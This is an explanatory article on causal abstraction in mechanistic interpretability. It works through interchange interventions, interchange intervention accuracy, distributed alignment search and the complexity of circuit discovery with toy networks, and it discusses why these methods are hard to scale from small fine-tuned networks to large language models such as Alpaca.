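# Scaling causal explanations from small fine-tuned networks to large language models

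## What it means to explain a neural network with a causal model

Causal abstraction is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. It explains a neural network by matching it to a short algorithm that a person can read. A researcher writes the algorithm and proposes which part of the network corresponds to each variable. The researcher then changes a variable and the matching part of the network together, and checks whether the algorithm and the network still give the same output. The method first succeeded on small networks with a single task. Large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of general text, are much harder to explain this way, partly because of their size and partly because it is less clear what a good result on them means.

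### Activations, layers and token positions

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using weights set in training, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes on a new list. The list that a layer produces for a given input is an *activation*, a vector with one entry per unit (or neuron). Because the weights are the same for every input, anything the network has computed about a particular input is in the activations.

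A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate vector at each token position. In a transformer, the design behind practically every current language model, this vector is called the *residual stream*. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the vector after layer 20 is the sum of the initial vector and the outputs of twenty layers. One component of each layer, attention, moves information between token positions, so the vector at the last token can depend on the whole prompt. A *site*, a place where one might look for a variable, is therefore identified by a token position as well as a layer.

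The networks in the early work were much smaller. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied a network with three layers and as few as 16 units in each. They also studied BERT, an early language model, after fine-tuning it (training it further) on one kind of sentence comparison. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) knew of no earlier attempt to apply such methods to a large general-purpose model. They studied Alpaca, which has seven billion weights, 32 layers, and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each token.

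Large language models differ from small fine-tuned networks in training as well as size. Training on a single task adapts the whole network to that task, and the researcher knows exactly which inputs matter. A pretrained model learns to continue text of every kind, so when it answers an arithmetic question, its activations also carry information about grammar, topic, tone and other features. Nothing in its training guarantees that it will represent what a researcher wants to study as a cleanly separated variable.

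### The algorithm, the network and the alignment

The standard teaching example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have long used to test relational reasoning. The input is four objects, W, X, Y and Z, and the task is to decide whether "W=X" has the same truth value as "Y=Z". The answer is yes for (A, A, B, B), where both pairs match, and for (A, B, C, D), where neither does. It is no for (A, B, C, C), where only one pair matches.

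The obvious algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, then compares the two results. Written as a *high-level causal model*, it has four input variables, two intermediate variables P = [W=X] and Q = [Y=Z], and an output [P=Q]. A causal model is a set of variables, each with its possible values and a rule that computes it from the others. It is causal because one can intervene on it, for example by setting P to false, overriding its rule, and letting the remaining rules run.

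A neural network is also a causal model, with units as variables and weights as rules. It is unusually convenient because we know the detailed model exactly. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, contrast this with the weather or the brain, where the detailed model is at best an approximation of something nobody can fully inspect. Even so, a person cannot understand a neural network by reading billions of exact rules.

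An *alignment* connects the two levels. In the formal theory of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, it assigns to each high-level variable its own set of low-level variables, with no overlaps, plus a function that translates their values into a value of the high-level variable. Units that belong to no set drop out of the account. The algorithm is then a *causal abstraction* of the network if two routes always lead to the same place:

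$$\tau(\mathcal{N}_{i}) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega(i)}$$

To compute the left side of the equation, one performs an intervention $i$ on the network $\mathcal{N}$, runs it, and translates the result into high-level terms with $\tau$. To compute the right side, one first translates the intervention with $\omega$, then performs it on the algorithm $\mathcal{A}$. The equation has to hold for every intervention that the alignment can translate. These include running the network normally on an input, so the equation also requires ordinary agreement on outputs, which is the easiest part to satisfy.

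### An interchange intervention by hand

Some settings of the activations don't make sense. If a unit only takes values between 0 and 3, forcing it to 500 reveals little about how the network normally works. The usual remedy is the *interchange intervention*, which uses values from real runs on two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. One runs the source input, records the value of a variable (or of the activations aligned with it), then runs the base input with that value in place of the base's own.

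On the base input (1, 1, 2, 2), P and Q are both true and the algorithm outputs "yes". On the source input (1, 2, 3, 4), both are false and the output is again "yes". If we run the base with P set to its value from the source, P becomes false while Q stays true. They now differ, so the output changes to "no". This pair is a good test because neither input gives "no" by itself.

To agree, a network has to contain something that one can lift out of the source run and drop into the base run with the same effect. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a network small enough to check on paper. Its first hidden layer has four units:

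$$h_1=\max(0,w-x),\quad h_2=\max(0,x-w),\quad h_3=\max(0,y-z),\quad h_4=\max(0,z-y)$$

The sum $p=h_1+h_2$ is the distance between the first two numbers and $q=h_3+h_4$ the distance between the last two. The rest of the network computes $\max(0,\;|p-q|-0.99p-0.99q)$, where zero means yes and anything above zero means no. If both distances are zero, the result is zero. If exactly one of them is zero, a sliver of one hundredth of the other survives, and the output is no. If neither is zero, the subtraction wipes everything out and the output is yes. (This fails if one distance is more than 199 times the other, which small whole numbers never reach.)

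The proposed alignment matches P with $h_1$ and $h_2$ together. The hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 0) on the base input and (0, 1, 0, 1) on the source input. Copying the first two entries from source to base gives (0, 1, 0, 0), so $p=1$ and $q=0$, and the output is $1-0.99=0.01$. An output above zero means "no", which is what the algorithm predicted.

One success could be luck, so the table shows the same test on four pairs. The last column shows the results for a worse alignment, which matches P with $h_1$ alone.

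| Base | Source | Algorithm after swapping P | Network, swapping $h_1$ and $h_2$ | Network, swapping $h_1$ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 4) | no | no | yes |
| (1, 1, 3, 4) | (2, 1, 5, 5) | yes | yes | yes |
| (1, 2, 3, 4) | (5, 5, 1, 2) | no | no | yes |
| (1, 1, 2, 2) | (3, 3, 4, 5) | yes | yes | yes |

*Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of such tests in which network and algorithm agree:

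$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\Big[\tau\big(\mathcal{N}_{Z\leftarrow Z(s)}(b)\big)=\mathcal{A}_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of base and source pairs, $V$ is the high-level variable, and $Z$ is the activations aligned with it. The subscript $Z\leftarrow Z(s)$ means "with $Z$ set to its value on the source". The function $\tau$ turns the network's raw output into yes or no, and the bracket is 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. The first alignment scores 4/4, or 1. The second scores 2/4, or 0.5, because $h_1$ registers a difference only when W is larger than X. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

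A full test would also swap Q alone, and swap P and Q together, taking each from a different source. With only three possible objects, there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 base and source pairs for each variable and 531,441 combinations for the double swap. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues used a program to verify that a somewhat larger hand-built network passes all of these tests. Nobody can list all the possible inputs to a language model, so its IIA is always an estimate from a sample.

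### Why reading an activation is not enough

A simpler way to look for P is to collect activations from many inputs and train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether W equals X. If the probe predicts accurately, the activations contain that information. Probing takes little compute and is very common, but the probe is a different model from the network under study, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses the information. In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the technique, Belinkov (2021) calls this disconnect a main limitation.

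A probe can recover information that a network never uses, as a toy example in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows. The network adds three numbers, i, j and k. One hidden unit holds i+j, a second holds i+j+k, a third holds k, and the output copies the second. For the input (2, 3, 4), the units hold 5, 9 and 4. A probe recovers i+j from the first unit without error, which could suggest that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third. An interchange intervention shows that it doesn't. If we replace the first unit's value with the one it takes on the source input (1, 1, 0), that algorithm predicts 2+4=6, but the network still outputs 9 because the first unit has no influence on anything. Large networks may well hold unused information too, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that information can survive from earlier processing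 without later layers ever accessing it.

Philosophers of mind draw a matching distinction. On the account that Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt, a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can get the property wrong. Probes address the first condition, while interventions address the second and, in a way, the third. Setting P to false when W and X are equal deliberately creates such an error, to test whether the output becomes wrong in the way the causal model predicts.

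Correct outputs also don't show that a network implements a particular algorithm. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that computes "both inputs are 1" correctly for all four input pairs. Its two hidden units each mix the two inputs, and it outputs true if their sum exceeds 1.8. Suppose someone aligns the first unit with the first input. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the algorithm outputs true after the swap. In the network, the first unit takes the value 0.60 from the source and the second keeps its 0.94, so the sum is only 1.54 and the output is false. The algorithm was still right, because the swaps succeed in rotated coordinates, where each input has its own direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such rotations. A failed test is therefore evidence against the combination of an algorithm and an alignment, and finding which one is at fault takes more work.

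### What a perfect score supports

If IIA is 1, the aligned activations play the variable's causal role on the tested inputs. Anyone who knows the algorithm can then predict the network's output even after a swap creates an internal state that no ordinary input would produce. This is much stronger than agreement on outputs. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to evaluate "(a and b) or c" using only examples of inputs and answers. The formula "(a or c) and (b or c)" always gives the same answer, so comparing outputs on ordinary inputs can't show which formula the model computes. The two formulas have different intermediate variables, and interventions can test for this difference.

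But a perfect score does not single out one algorithm. Wu and colleagues say that it identifies a correct causal structure, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction". In the hand-built network, for example, an algorithm that stores P, has no variable Q, and compares Y with Z only in its last step also scores 1 on every swap of P. This ambiguity is harmless because both algorithms describe the network correctly, and the one with Q is just more detailed. The ambiguity is more troubling when the alignment can use any transformation of the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm for the task can then be made to fit.

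A low score is even weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues argue that failing to find a structure does not prove it is absent, because the search may not cover the form in which the network encodes the variable, and because researchers can only test the algorithms they think of.

### Comparing the score with a baseline

An IIA of 0.8 may be no evidence for the causal model. Suppose that W and X differ in 90% of the inputs. Base and source then have the same value of P in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs, and in those pairs the swap should not change the output. A unit that has no effect on the output would therefore score 0.82 if it were aligned with P in a network that solves the task. If W and X are equal in half of the inputs, the same unit scores 0.5. Objects drawn at random from a large set are rarely equal, so the experimenter has to set the proportion of equal pairs deliberately.

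Unbalanced answers cause the same problem, because a swap that pushes the network toward the most common answer is scored as correct on every pair where that answer is expected. In the Alpaca study, the task was to say whether a price lay between two bounds, and Wu and colleagues measured the baseline score by swapping along randomly chosen directions. The baseline was about 0.50 for two of their four candidate algorithms and about 0.60 for the other two. One of the algorithms with the higher baseline scored 0.72 at best, only about 0.12 above it. The highest score to expect also needs checking, because a network that often gets the plain question wrong will usually get the swapped one wrong too. Alpaca solved the task only 85% of the time.

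Another precaution is to choose the pairs so that the expected answer always differs from the original one, as in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024). A swap that has no effect then scores zero. In a yes-or-no task, however, an intervention that flipped every answer, whatever the source, would score perfectly. Including pairs whose answer should stay the same makes it possible to detect such an intervention.

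## How alignments are found in small networks trained for one task

After writing down an algorithm, a researcher has to find the part of the network that matches each of its variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) uses "what-then-where" for methods that settle the algorithm first and then search the activations. Early studies searched by trying candidate locations one after another. DAS replaced this with gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks, and found matches that the older search had missed.

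### Trying one location after another

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) searched a fine-tuned BERT for a single variable. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true. They wrote a dataset of 2,678 sentence pairs, called MoNLI. The sentences in each pair differ by one word, and one of the two differing words is more general than the other. For example, "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", because flowers are plants. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of entailment. The obvious algorithm works out the relation between the two words, stores it in a variable, and reverses it if the sentences contain "not".

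The search covered only three tokens in each of BERT's 12 layers: the original word, its replacement, and a summary token that BERT adds at the start of every input and uses for the final classification. Each test replaced the entire vector at one of these 36 locations with the vector from another example. The 2,678 examples form about 7 million ordered pairs, so testing every pair at every location would have taken roughly 260 million swaps, more than the researchers could run. They tried a random sample of swaps at each location, picked the most promising location (layer 3, above the replacement word), and ran all 7 million swaps there.

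The researchers then looked for subsets of examples within which every swap gave the output that the algorithm predicted. The largest contained 98 examples, and the next three contained 63, 47 and 37. If the swaps had merely randomised BERT's answers, even one subset larger than 20 would have been extremely unlikely. But 98 examples are less than 4% of the dataset, and they involve only 13 of its 69 specific words, so the match held within a small set of related words.

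*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* applied the same approach to harder sentences, with quantifiers, adjectives and negations that interact. For each of 13 variables in a tree-shaped algorithm, the search tested dozens of locations, with a million swaps at each. The best match was for the relation between the two object noun phrases, at layer 4 of BERT. From a sample of 1,000 examples that BERT had answered correctly, the match held without exception on a subset of 383. For the other variables, the largest such subsets had between 55 and 214 examples. In an LSTM, an older kind of network that got only 46% of the test questions right, no variable matched on more than 25 examples.

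These subset sizes are lower than a typical IIA would suggest because every swap between examples in the subset must succeed. If nine swaps in ten succeeded and the failures were scattered at random, IIA would be 0.9, but the largest subset without failures among 1,000 examples would contain only about 40. A subset of 383 is therefore strong evidence of some real structure, but weaker evidence for that exact variable. When *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* tested a slightly different algorithm, whose variable also included the subject noun of the premise, the largest subset shrank only to 372.

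This search requires either testing every candidate alignment or guessing which ones to leave out, which risks missing a good one. It also assumes that each variable has its own neurons. Both studies swapped whole vectors, so they could not have separated two variables stored in the same vector. Dividing the vector into groups of neurons helps only a little. There are about 601 million ways to choose 16 neurons from a layer of 32, and possibly none of them works, because each neuron may carry a mixture of both variables. In their 2025 account of the theory, Geiger and colleagues regard such mixtures as typical of neural networks.

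### How distributed alignment search works

Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS in 2023 to remove both limits. It searches for a variable along learned directions in the activation vector. Each direction can involve any number of neurons. The procedure for one variable is as follows.

1. Choose a site, and choose a number of dimensions *k* for the variable.
2. Run the base input and the source input, and record the activation vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the site.
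3. Multiply both vectors by an orthogonal matrix $R$. This re-describes each vector in a new set of perpendicular axes, without stretching it.
4. Replace the first *k* coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
5. Rotate the result back, put it in place of $h_b$, and let the rest of the network run.
6. Compare the network's output with the output of the algorithm after the corresponding swap, and adjust $R$ to reduce the difference.

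Steps 3 to 5 amount to one formula for the new activation:

$$h_b' = R^{\top}\big[(I-M_k)\,R\,h_b + M_k\,R\,h_s\big]$$

Here the matrix $M_k$ keeps the first *k* coordinates and sets the others to zero, while $I-M_k$ does the opposite. Because $R$ is orthogonal, its transpose $R^{\top}$ undoes it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the operation as ordinary activation patching (another name for the interchange intervention) in a transformed basis.

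Training searches for the matrix that minimises

$$\sum_{(b,s)} \mathrm{CE}\Big(\mathcal{N}_{h\leftarrow h_b'}(b),\; \mathcal{A}_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)\Big)$$

CE stands for cross-entropy, a penalty that is small when the network gives high probability to the answer that the algorithm predicts. Gradient descent can search for $R$ because the penalty varies smoothly with it, whereas a choice between groups of neurons is all or nothing. The network's weights stay frozen, and training changes only the description of the activations. DAS therefore can only search for interventions to which the network already responds in the predicted way, and cannot train it to do the task differently.

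If the algorithm has two variables, each gets a separate block of coordinates. Some training examples replace one block with values from one source, and others replace both blocks, each with values from a different source. Coordinates outside the blocks keep their base values, so they can carry activity unrelated to the hypothesis.

In this version, researchers still choose the site and the number of dimensions, *k*, by hand, though Wu and colleagues later made *k* learnable. The outcome also depends on the random matrix from which training starts, so Geiger and colleagues ran each search three times and kept the best result. Because a rotation is linear, it could not completely isolate a variable that a network stored along a curve, though in principle an invertible non-linear function could replace $R$.

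### A variable on the diagonal

Two neurons are enough to show what the rotation adds. Suppose a network receives two numbers, *p* and *q*, and has to output 3*p* + *q*. Its hidden layer has two neurons,

$$h_1=p+q,\qquad h_2=p-q,$$

and its output is $2h_1+h_2$, which equals 3*p* + *q*. The hypothesis is that the hidden layer stores *p* as a variable, separately from *q*. Yet neither neuron holds *p*, since each of them changes when *q* does.

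Take the base input *p* = 1, *q* = 2, with hidden activations (3, −1) and output 5. For the source take *p* = 4, *q* = 3, with hidden activations (7, 1) and output 15. If we swap *p* alone, the algorithm computes 3·4 + 2 = 14. No exchange of whole neurons gives that result:

| Taken from the source | Hidden activations after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (3, −1) | 5 |
| first neuron | (7, −1) | 13 |
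| second neuron | (3, 1) | 7 |
| both neurons | (7, 1) | 15 |
| coordinate along the diagonal | (6, 2) | 14 |

For the last row, we turn the axes by 45 degrees:

$$R=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first new coordinate is $(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$, which is $\sqrt2\,p$ and doesn't depend on *q*. The second is $-\sqrt2\,q$. In these coordinates the base is (1.41, −2.83) and the source is (5.66, −4.24). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (5.66, −2.83), and rotating back gives (6, 2). These are the activations the network produces for *p* = 4 and *q* = 2.

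DAS has to find the 45-degree rotation from examples, and one example is not enough. With the same base and source, rotating the axes by only about 8 degrees also gives 14, by coincidence. A second source, with *p* = 1 and *q* = 5, distinguishes the two angles. Its *p* is the same as the base's, so the swap should leave the output at 5. It does at 45 degrees, but at 8 degrees the swap also transfers some of *q*, and the output is 10.4. The search therefore needs pairs in which the variable stays the same while everything else changes as much as it needs pairs in which the variable changes.

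### The equality network

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a small feed-forward network trained for the hierarchical equality task. They represented each object by a random vector and used layers of 16 or 32 units. They trained the network on 1.92 million generated examples until it correctly answered all of them and every test example built from unseen objects. For each candidate algorithm, they then generated 640,000 more examples of base and source inputs and used them to learn a rotation. Both answers were equally common, so guessing would score 0.5.

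All three candidate algorithms solve the task perfectly. One stores both equality relations, P and Q. Another stores only P, and the last stores only the identity of the first object and does all the computation in the final step. The table gives each algorithm's best IIA in the first layer, on the examples used to learn the rotation.

| Variables in the algorithm | DAS | Nearest neuron-level alignment | Best window of neurons |
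|---|---|---|---|
| both equality relations | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| first equality relation only | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The perfect score came from the network with 16 units, with eight dimensions for each relation, so the two variables filled the entire layer. With one dimension each, the score was still 0.88. It never exceeded 0.67 in the second layer and was close to 0.5 in the third, presumably because the later layers have already merged the two relations into an answer and no longer contain a separate P to swap.

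DAS does much better than neuron-level search, but the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage because neither neuron-level figure is the best that whole neurons could achieve. The "best window" comes from a search over groups of adjacent neurons, which tried only 32 groups in the runtime comparison. The order of neurons in such a layer is arbitrary, so the search could easily miss a variable stored in a few scattered neurons. The "nearest" alignment rounds each axis of the learned rotation to a single neuron, so it depends on which rotation was learned. Still, the learned rotations turned most of the axes, which suggests that the relations were spread over many neurons.

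DAS can also miss an alignment that exists. With 16 units and eight dimensions per variable, the search for both relations scored 1.00, while the search for P alone scored 0.90. But a rotation that works for both relations must also work for P, because its training included swaps of P by itself. If both searches used the same trained network, as the set-up suggests, the search for P failed to find a rotation that exists, even after three attempts.

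Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the subspace for P held the two objects W and X themselves. If it did, swapping it would carry over their equality even if the network had not computed equality at that point. They froze the first rotation and learned another inside the subspace to look for the identity of the first object, but the score was at most 0.51. As far as a linear search could detect, the subspace encoded whether the objects matched but not which objects they were.

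They also ran DAS on networks with random, untrained weights, which solve the task only half the time. The search could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. This supports the result for a layer of 16 or 32 units but is a reason to be cautious about much wider ones.

### The fine-tuned language model

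The other test used MoNLI and BERT again. This time the algorithm had two variables, the relation between the two words and the presence of "not". The model had already been fine-tuned on general inference questions, and Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned it further until it answered all MoNLI examples correctly, including held-out ones. Each of BERT's vectors has 768 entries, so a rotation covering all the tokens at once would have been too large to learn. They therefore searched only at the summary token, in layers 7, 9 and 11.

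At layer 9, IIA was 1.00 with 256 dimensions for each variable and 0.96 with 64. With 256 dimensions, it was 0.67 at layer 7 and 0.86 at layer 11, so the choice of layer mattered much more than the exact size of the subspace. Rounding to whole neurons reduced the best score to 0.51, no better than guessing. The earlier search on this task had found a consistent match on only 98 examples, but it used a different fine-tuned model, a different location and the stricter measure, so the rotation may not explain all of the improvement.

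In this task, the experiment on the contents of the subspace gave the opposite result. Using a further rotation inside the subspace for the word relation, Geiger and colleagues found the identity of a single word with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the apparent representation of entailment was a "data structure" holding two word identities. Swapping it brings in both words from the source, and with them their relation, so every prediction about the relation comes true even though the network may compute the relation only later. A perfect IIA had shown that the subspace controls the answer as the variable should, but it took another hypothesis and another search to test whether the variable's name correctly described the contents.

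### Why these cases were favourable

Both networks answered practically every question correctly, so mistakes on the task itself could not explain a failed swap.

Geiger and colleagues found in 2020 that a BERT trained on general inference data got 94% of the MoNLI examples without "not" right but only 2% of those with it, because it ignored the negation almost entirely. Adding a second general dataset to the training barely changed this. BERT behaved like the algorithm only after fine-tuning on negated examples, so searching the more general model for the algorithm would have been of little use.

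Data were also plentiful. DAS needs pairs of inputs that differ in the chosen variable, each with the output that the algorithm predicts after the swap. For the equality task, a short program can generate any number of these from random vectors. Sentences took more care, even in this narrow setting, because the researchers had to choose replacement words with a definite relation to the rest of the pair. For "car" and "tree", for example, it is unclear what the answer should be.

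Researchers had few sites to search for an alignment. The equality network has three layers and no token positions, and for BERT the search covered three layers at one token whose role in the final answer was already known. Choosing a site by hand takes little work under those conditions.

Finally, the list of plausible algorithms was short. Psychologists had long assumed that people solve hierarchical equality by first computing P and Q, and the algorithm for MoNLI is little more than a description of how the dataset was built. Three candidates per task were enough to find one with a perfect score.

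## How the number of candidate alignments grows with the model

To find one variable in a network, a researcher has to choose a layer, a token position, a number of dimensions, a subspace with that many dimensions, and a hypothesis that defines the variable. The first three choices allowed a few dozen combinations in the equality network, but they allow millions in a language model. The choice of subspace has by far the most options of the five, and it is made by gradient descent. The researcher still has to make the other four.

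### Layers, tokens and dimensions

The smaller equality network has three sites, one per layer, with 16 units in each. A variable could take up 1 to 16 dimensions at each site, so testing every combination would take 3 × 16 = 48 runs of DAS for one variable. Geiger and colleagues tried three sizes at each layer, which covers nine of the 48 combinations.

Alpaca has 32 layers, and its prompt in the price task has about 80 tokens, which gives 2,560 sites. The subspace aligned at each site can have up to 4,096 dimensions, so testing every size at every site would take 10,485,760 runs per variable. At ten minutes a run, close to what the equality network needed, this would take about 200 years on one GPU.

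However, these three factors only multiply, so doubling the layers, the tokens and the width makes the count eight times larger. A researcher can also skip many sizes, because similar sizes often give similar scores. Trying only powers of two would reduce the 4,096 sizes to 13 and the total to 33,280 runs. Wu and colleagues warn that trying only a few sizes risks missing structure. Their Boundless DAS learns the size during training, so each site needs only one run.

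The count of 2,560 also assumes that each variable is located at a single token. A model could spread a variable over several tokens, and 80 positions have 3,160 pairs and about 10²⁴ subsets. One could instead join the vectors of all the tokens and learn a single rotation for the result, but the number of entries in the rotation matrix is the square of the joined vector's width. The matrix has 16.8 million entries for one token, 67 million for two, and 107 billion for all 80, which is about 15 times the number of weights in Alpaca. According to the project page for the Alpaca study, Stanford NLP's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), the method could not search over groups of tokens at that time.

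An algorithm with two variables has 2,560², or about 6.6 million, pairs of sites. It takes less compute here to search for each variable separately, then test both swaps together at the best sites.

### Subspaces and hypotheses

If every variable had its own neurons, a vector with *d* entries would offer 2^*d* groups of neurons to test. This number grows exponentially, doubling with each additional neuron. Subspaces are harder to count because directions vary continuously, so there are infinitely many candidates between any two. We can instead count the independent parameters needed to specify a subspace.

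The DAS formula for the new activation can be rearranged as

$$h_b' = h_b + P\,(h_s-h_b),\qquad P=R^{\top}M_kR.$$

The swap depends on the rotation $R$ only through $P$, the projection onto the chosen subspace. Turning the axes within the subspace, or within the remaining directions, changes $R$ but not the swap. A $d \times d$ orthogonal matrix has $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters. Of these, $k(k-1)/2$ turn the axes within the $k$-dimensional subspace and $(d-k)(d-k-1)/2$ turn the remaining axes, which leaves $k(d-k)$ that affect the swap. This is 1 for one direction among two neurons (the angle in the diagonal example) and 64 for eight dimensions out of 16.

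| | Equality network | Alpaca, price task |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 3 | 2,560 |
| Width of each vector | 16 | 4,096 |
| Combinations of site and size | 48 | 10,485,760 |
| Groups of neurons per vector | 65,536 | about 10¹²³³ |
| Free parameters of a half-width subspace | 64 | 4,194,304 |

Even 64 parameters are too many to search by enumeration, since trying every combination of ten settings for each would take 10⁶⁴ tests. Gradient descent avoids this by calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect the penalty, then adjusting all of them at once. Its work per step grows with the number of parameters, but far more slowly than the number of combinations, which grows exponentially. In BERT, there are about 4 × 10⁵⁶ ways to choose 32 neurons out of 768. Geiger and colleagues estimated that testing them all would take 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds, compared with 1,105 seconds for DAS. However,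 DAS examines only the candidates along its path, so it can stop at one that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

Gradient descent also does not choose the hypothesis. The equality task with three possible objects has 81 inputs, and a yes-or-no variable can divide them into two groups in 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, ways. "W equals X" is one of these divisions, and almost all the others have no short description. Researchers therefore test the few they can name, and each requires its own training data and search over sites.

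### Why a failed search is ambiguous

When every score stays near the baseline, the network may lack the variable, or the search may have missed it, sometimes because of the sites chosen. In the Alpaca study, the search covered every fifth layer, seven in all. Such a search would miss a variable present in only one randomly chosen layer 78% of the time, but it would always cover at least one layer of a variable that persisted through five consecutive layers. Persistence is plausible, though not guaranteed, because each layer adds to the residual stream and does not overwrite it. In BERT, a study limited to layer 7 would have missed the exact match at layer 9.

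Optimisation can also fail at the right site, as it apparently did in the search for the first equality relation alone. More random starts reduce that risk but would not help with a variable stored along a curve. If a model stores the same variable at two tokens and the search swaps only one copy, the other may keep the output from changing.

A failed search for a variable is some evidence that the variable is absent, and the evidence is stronger the more often the search finds variables that are present. Suppose a researcher initially gives the variable a 50% chance of being present, and the search never reports a variable that is absent. If the search detects a variable that is present 60% of the time, a failure lowers the probability from 50% to 29%. With a detection rate of 95%, the probability falls to 5%.

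Nobody knows this rate for a pretrained model, but one could estimate it on networks where the answer is known. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), benchmarks whose circuits are known by construction provide the clearest established ground truth for locating circuits. Success on these benchmarks would show that a search works under those conditions. The rate could be lower in a pretrained model, which may store its variables less tidily.

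### How hard it is to find a circuit

Complexity theory can help determine whether better algorithms could make such searches reliable, but the available results concern a related problem, circuit discovery. In circuit discovery, the researcher first looks for a subnetwork responsible for some behaviour, called a *circuit*, and then works out what it computes. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses this problem for multi-layer perceptrons, networks of plain stacked layers that also form part of every transformer. Its circuits are sets of individual neurons, so its theorems are closer to neuron-level alignment search than to DAS.

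In the simplest version of the problem, we are given a network $M$, one input $x$ and a number $u$, and must find a circuit $C$ of at most $u$ neurons that gives $C(x)=M(x)$ on its own, or report that none exists. This problem is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Checking a proposed circuit, however, takes only a single run.

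The problem is harder if the circuit must match the network on all possible inputs. Checking one candidate then means ruling out a counterexample anywhere in the input space, which puts the problem in $\Sigma_2^p$, a complexity class believed to be harder than NP. Adolfi and colleagues use this gap to help explain "interpretability illusions", in which a simplified account matches the network on the inputs tested but fails on others.

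The difficulty remains even when the networks are shallow. For many of the problems studied, it also remains when an approximate answer is enough, such as a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or when the algorithm only has to be right with high probability.

Finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit is a more modest goal, and it is tractable. Such a circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break that behaviour. If neurons are removed one at a time in any fixed order, the behaviour must break at some point, because the full network produces it and the empty one does not. The neurons left just before that point form a quasi-minimal circuit. Binary search finds such a point in about 10 checks for 1,000 neurons and 20 for a million. However, the circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing.

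A toy network in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how much the standard matters. It has two true-or-false inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. One component outputs $x_2$, two output $x_1$, two output $x_1\oplus x_2$ (true if exactly one input is true), and one is always false. The network combines all six outputs with $\oplus$, so the duplicates cancel and the result is $x_2$.

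| Standard | A circuit that meets it |
|---|---|
| Removing some component breaks it | all six components |
| Removing any single component breaks it | $x_2,\;x_1,\;x_1$ |
| Removing any group of components breaks it | $x_1,\;x_1\oplus x_2$ |
| No smaller circuit works | $x_2$ |

The circuits in the last two rows share no components, yet both reproduce the network exactly. A researcher who found either one would be wrong to call it the only correct circuit.

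### Why trained networks may be easier

Hardness proofs of this kind translate a problem known to be hard, such as a logic puzzle, into a network, so that anyone who could find the circuit could also solve the puzzle. They show that some networks are hard to analyse, but training may rarely or never produce such networks, and the networks it does produce may have regularities that a search can exploit.

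*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) and other work on guarantees exploit regularities that researchers build in. A related result about inputs shows how much this can help. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves that checking whether a system can do without one of its inputs is intractable in general. But for a digit classifier with 16 image blocks, each with four possible values, the classifier's decision-tree structure made it possible to answer the question without checking all 4.3 billion combinations. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve its predictions on 510 held-out inputs, but 15 were necessary across all combinations. The structure was known from the start in this case, and discovering it in a pretrained model would take additional work.

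NP-hard problems are also often solvable in practice. Hadad and colleagues reduced the search for the smallest circuit to another NP-complete problem, for which good solvers exist. On a network of 31 neurons, the method gave a lower bound on the size of any valid circuit. In some runs, a simple procedure that removed neurons one by one had already found a circuit of that size, so no smaller valid circuit was possible.

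Adolfi and colleagues doubt that finding circuits in real networks is much easier than in the worst case. They cite experiments in which different heuristics found different circuits, or circuits that did not reproduce the network's behaviour. They take these failures as signs that worst-case analysis gives a lower bound on the real difficulty. The experiments are weaker evidence than the theorems, since poor heuristics would fail in the same ways on an easy problem.

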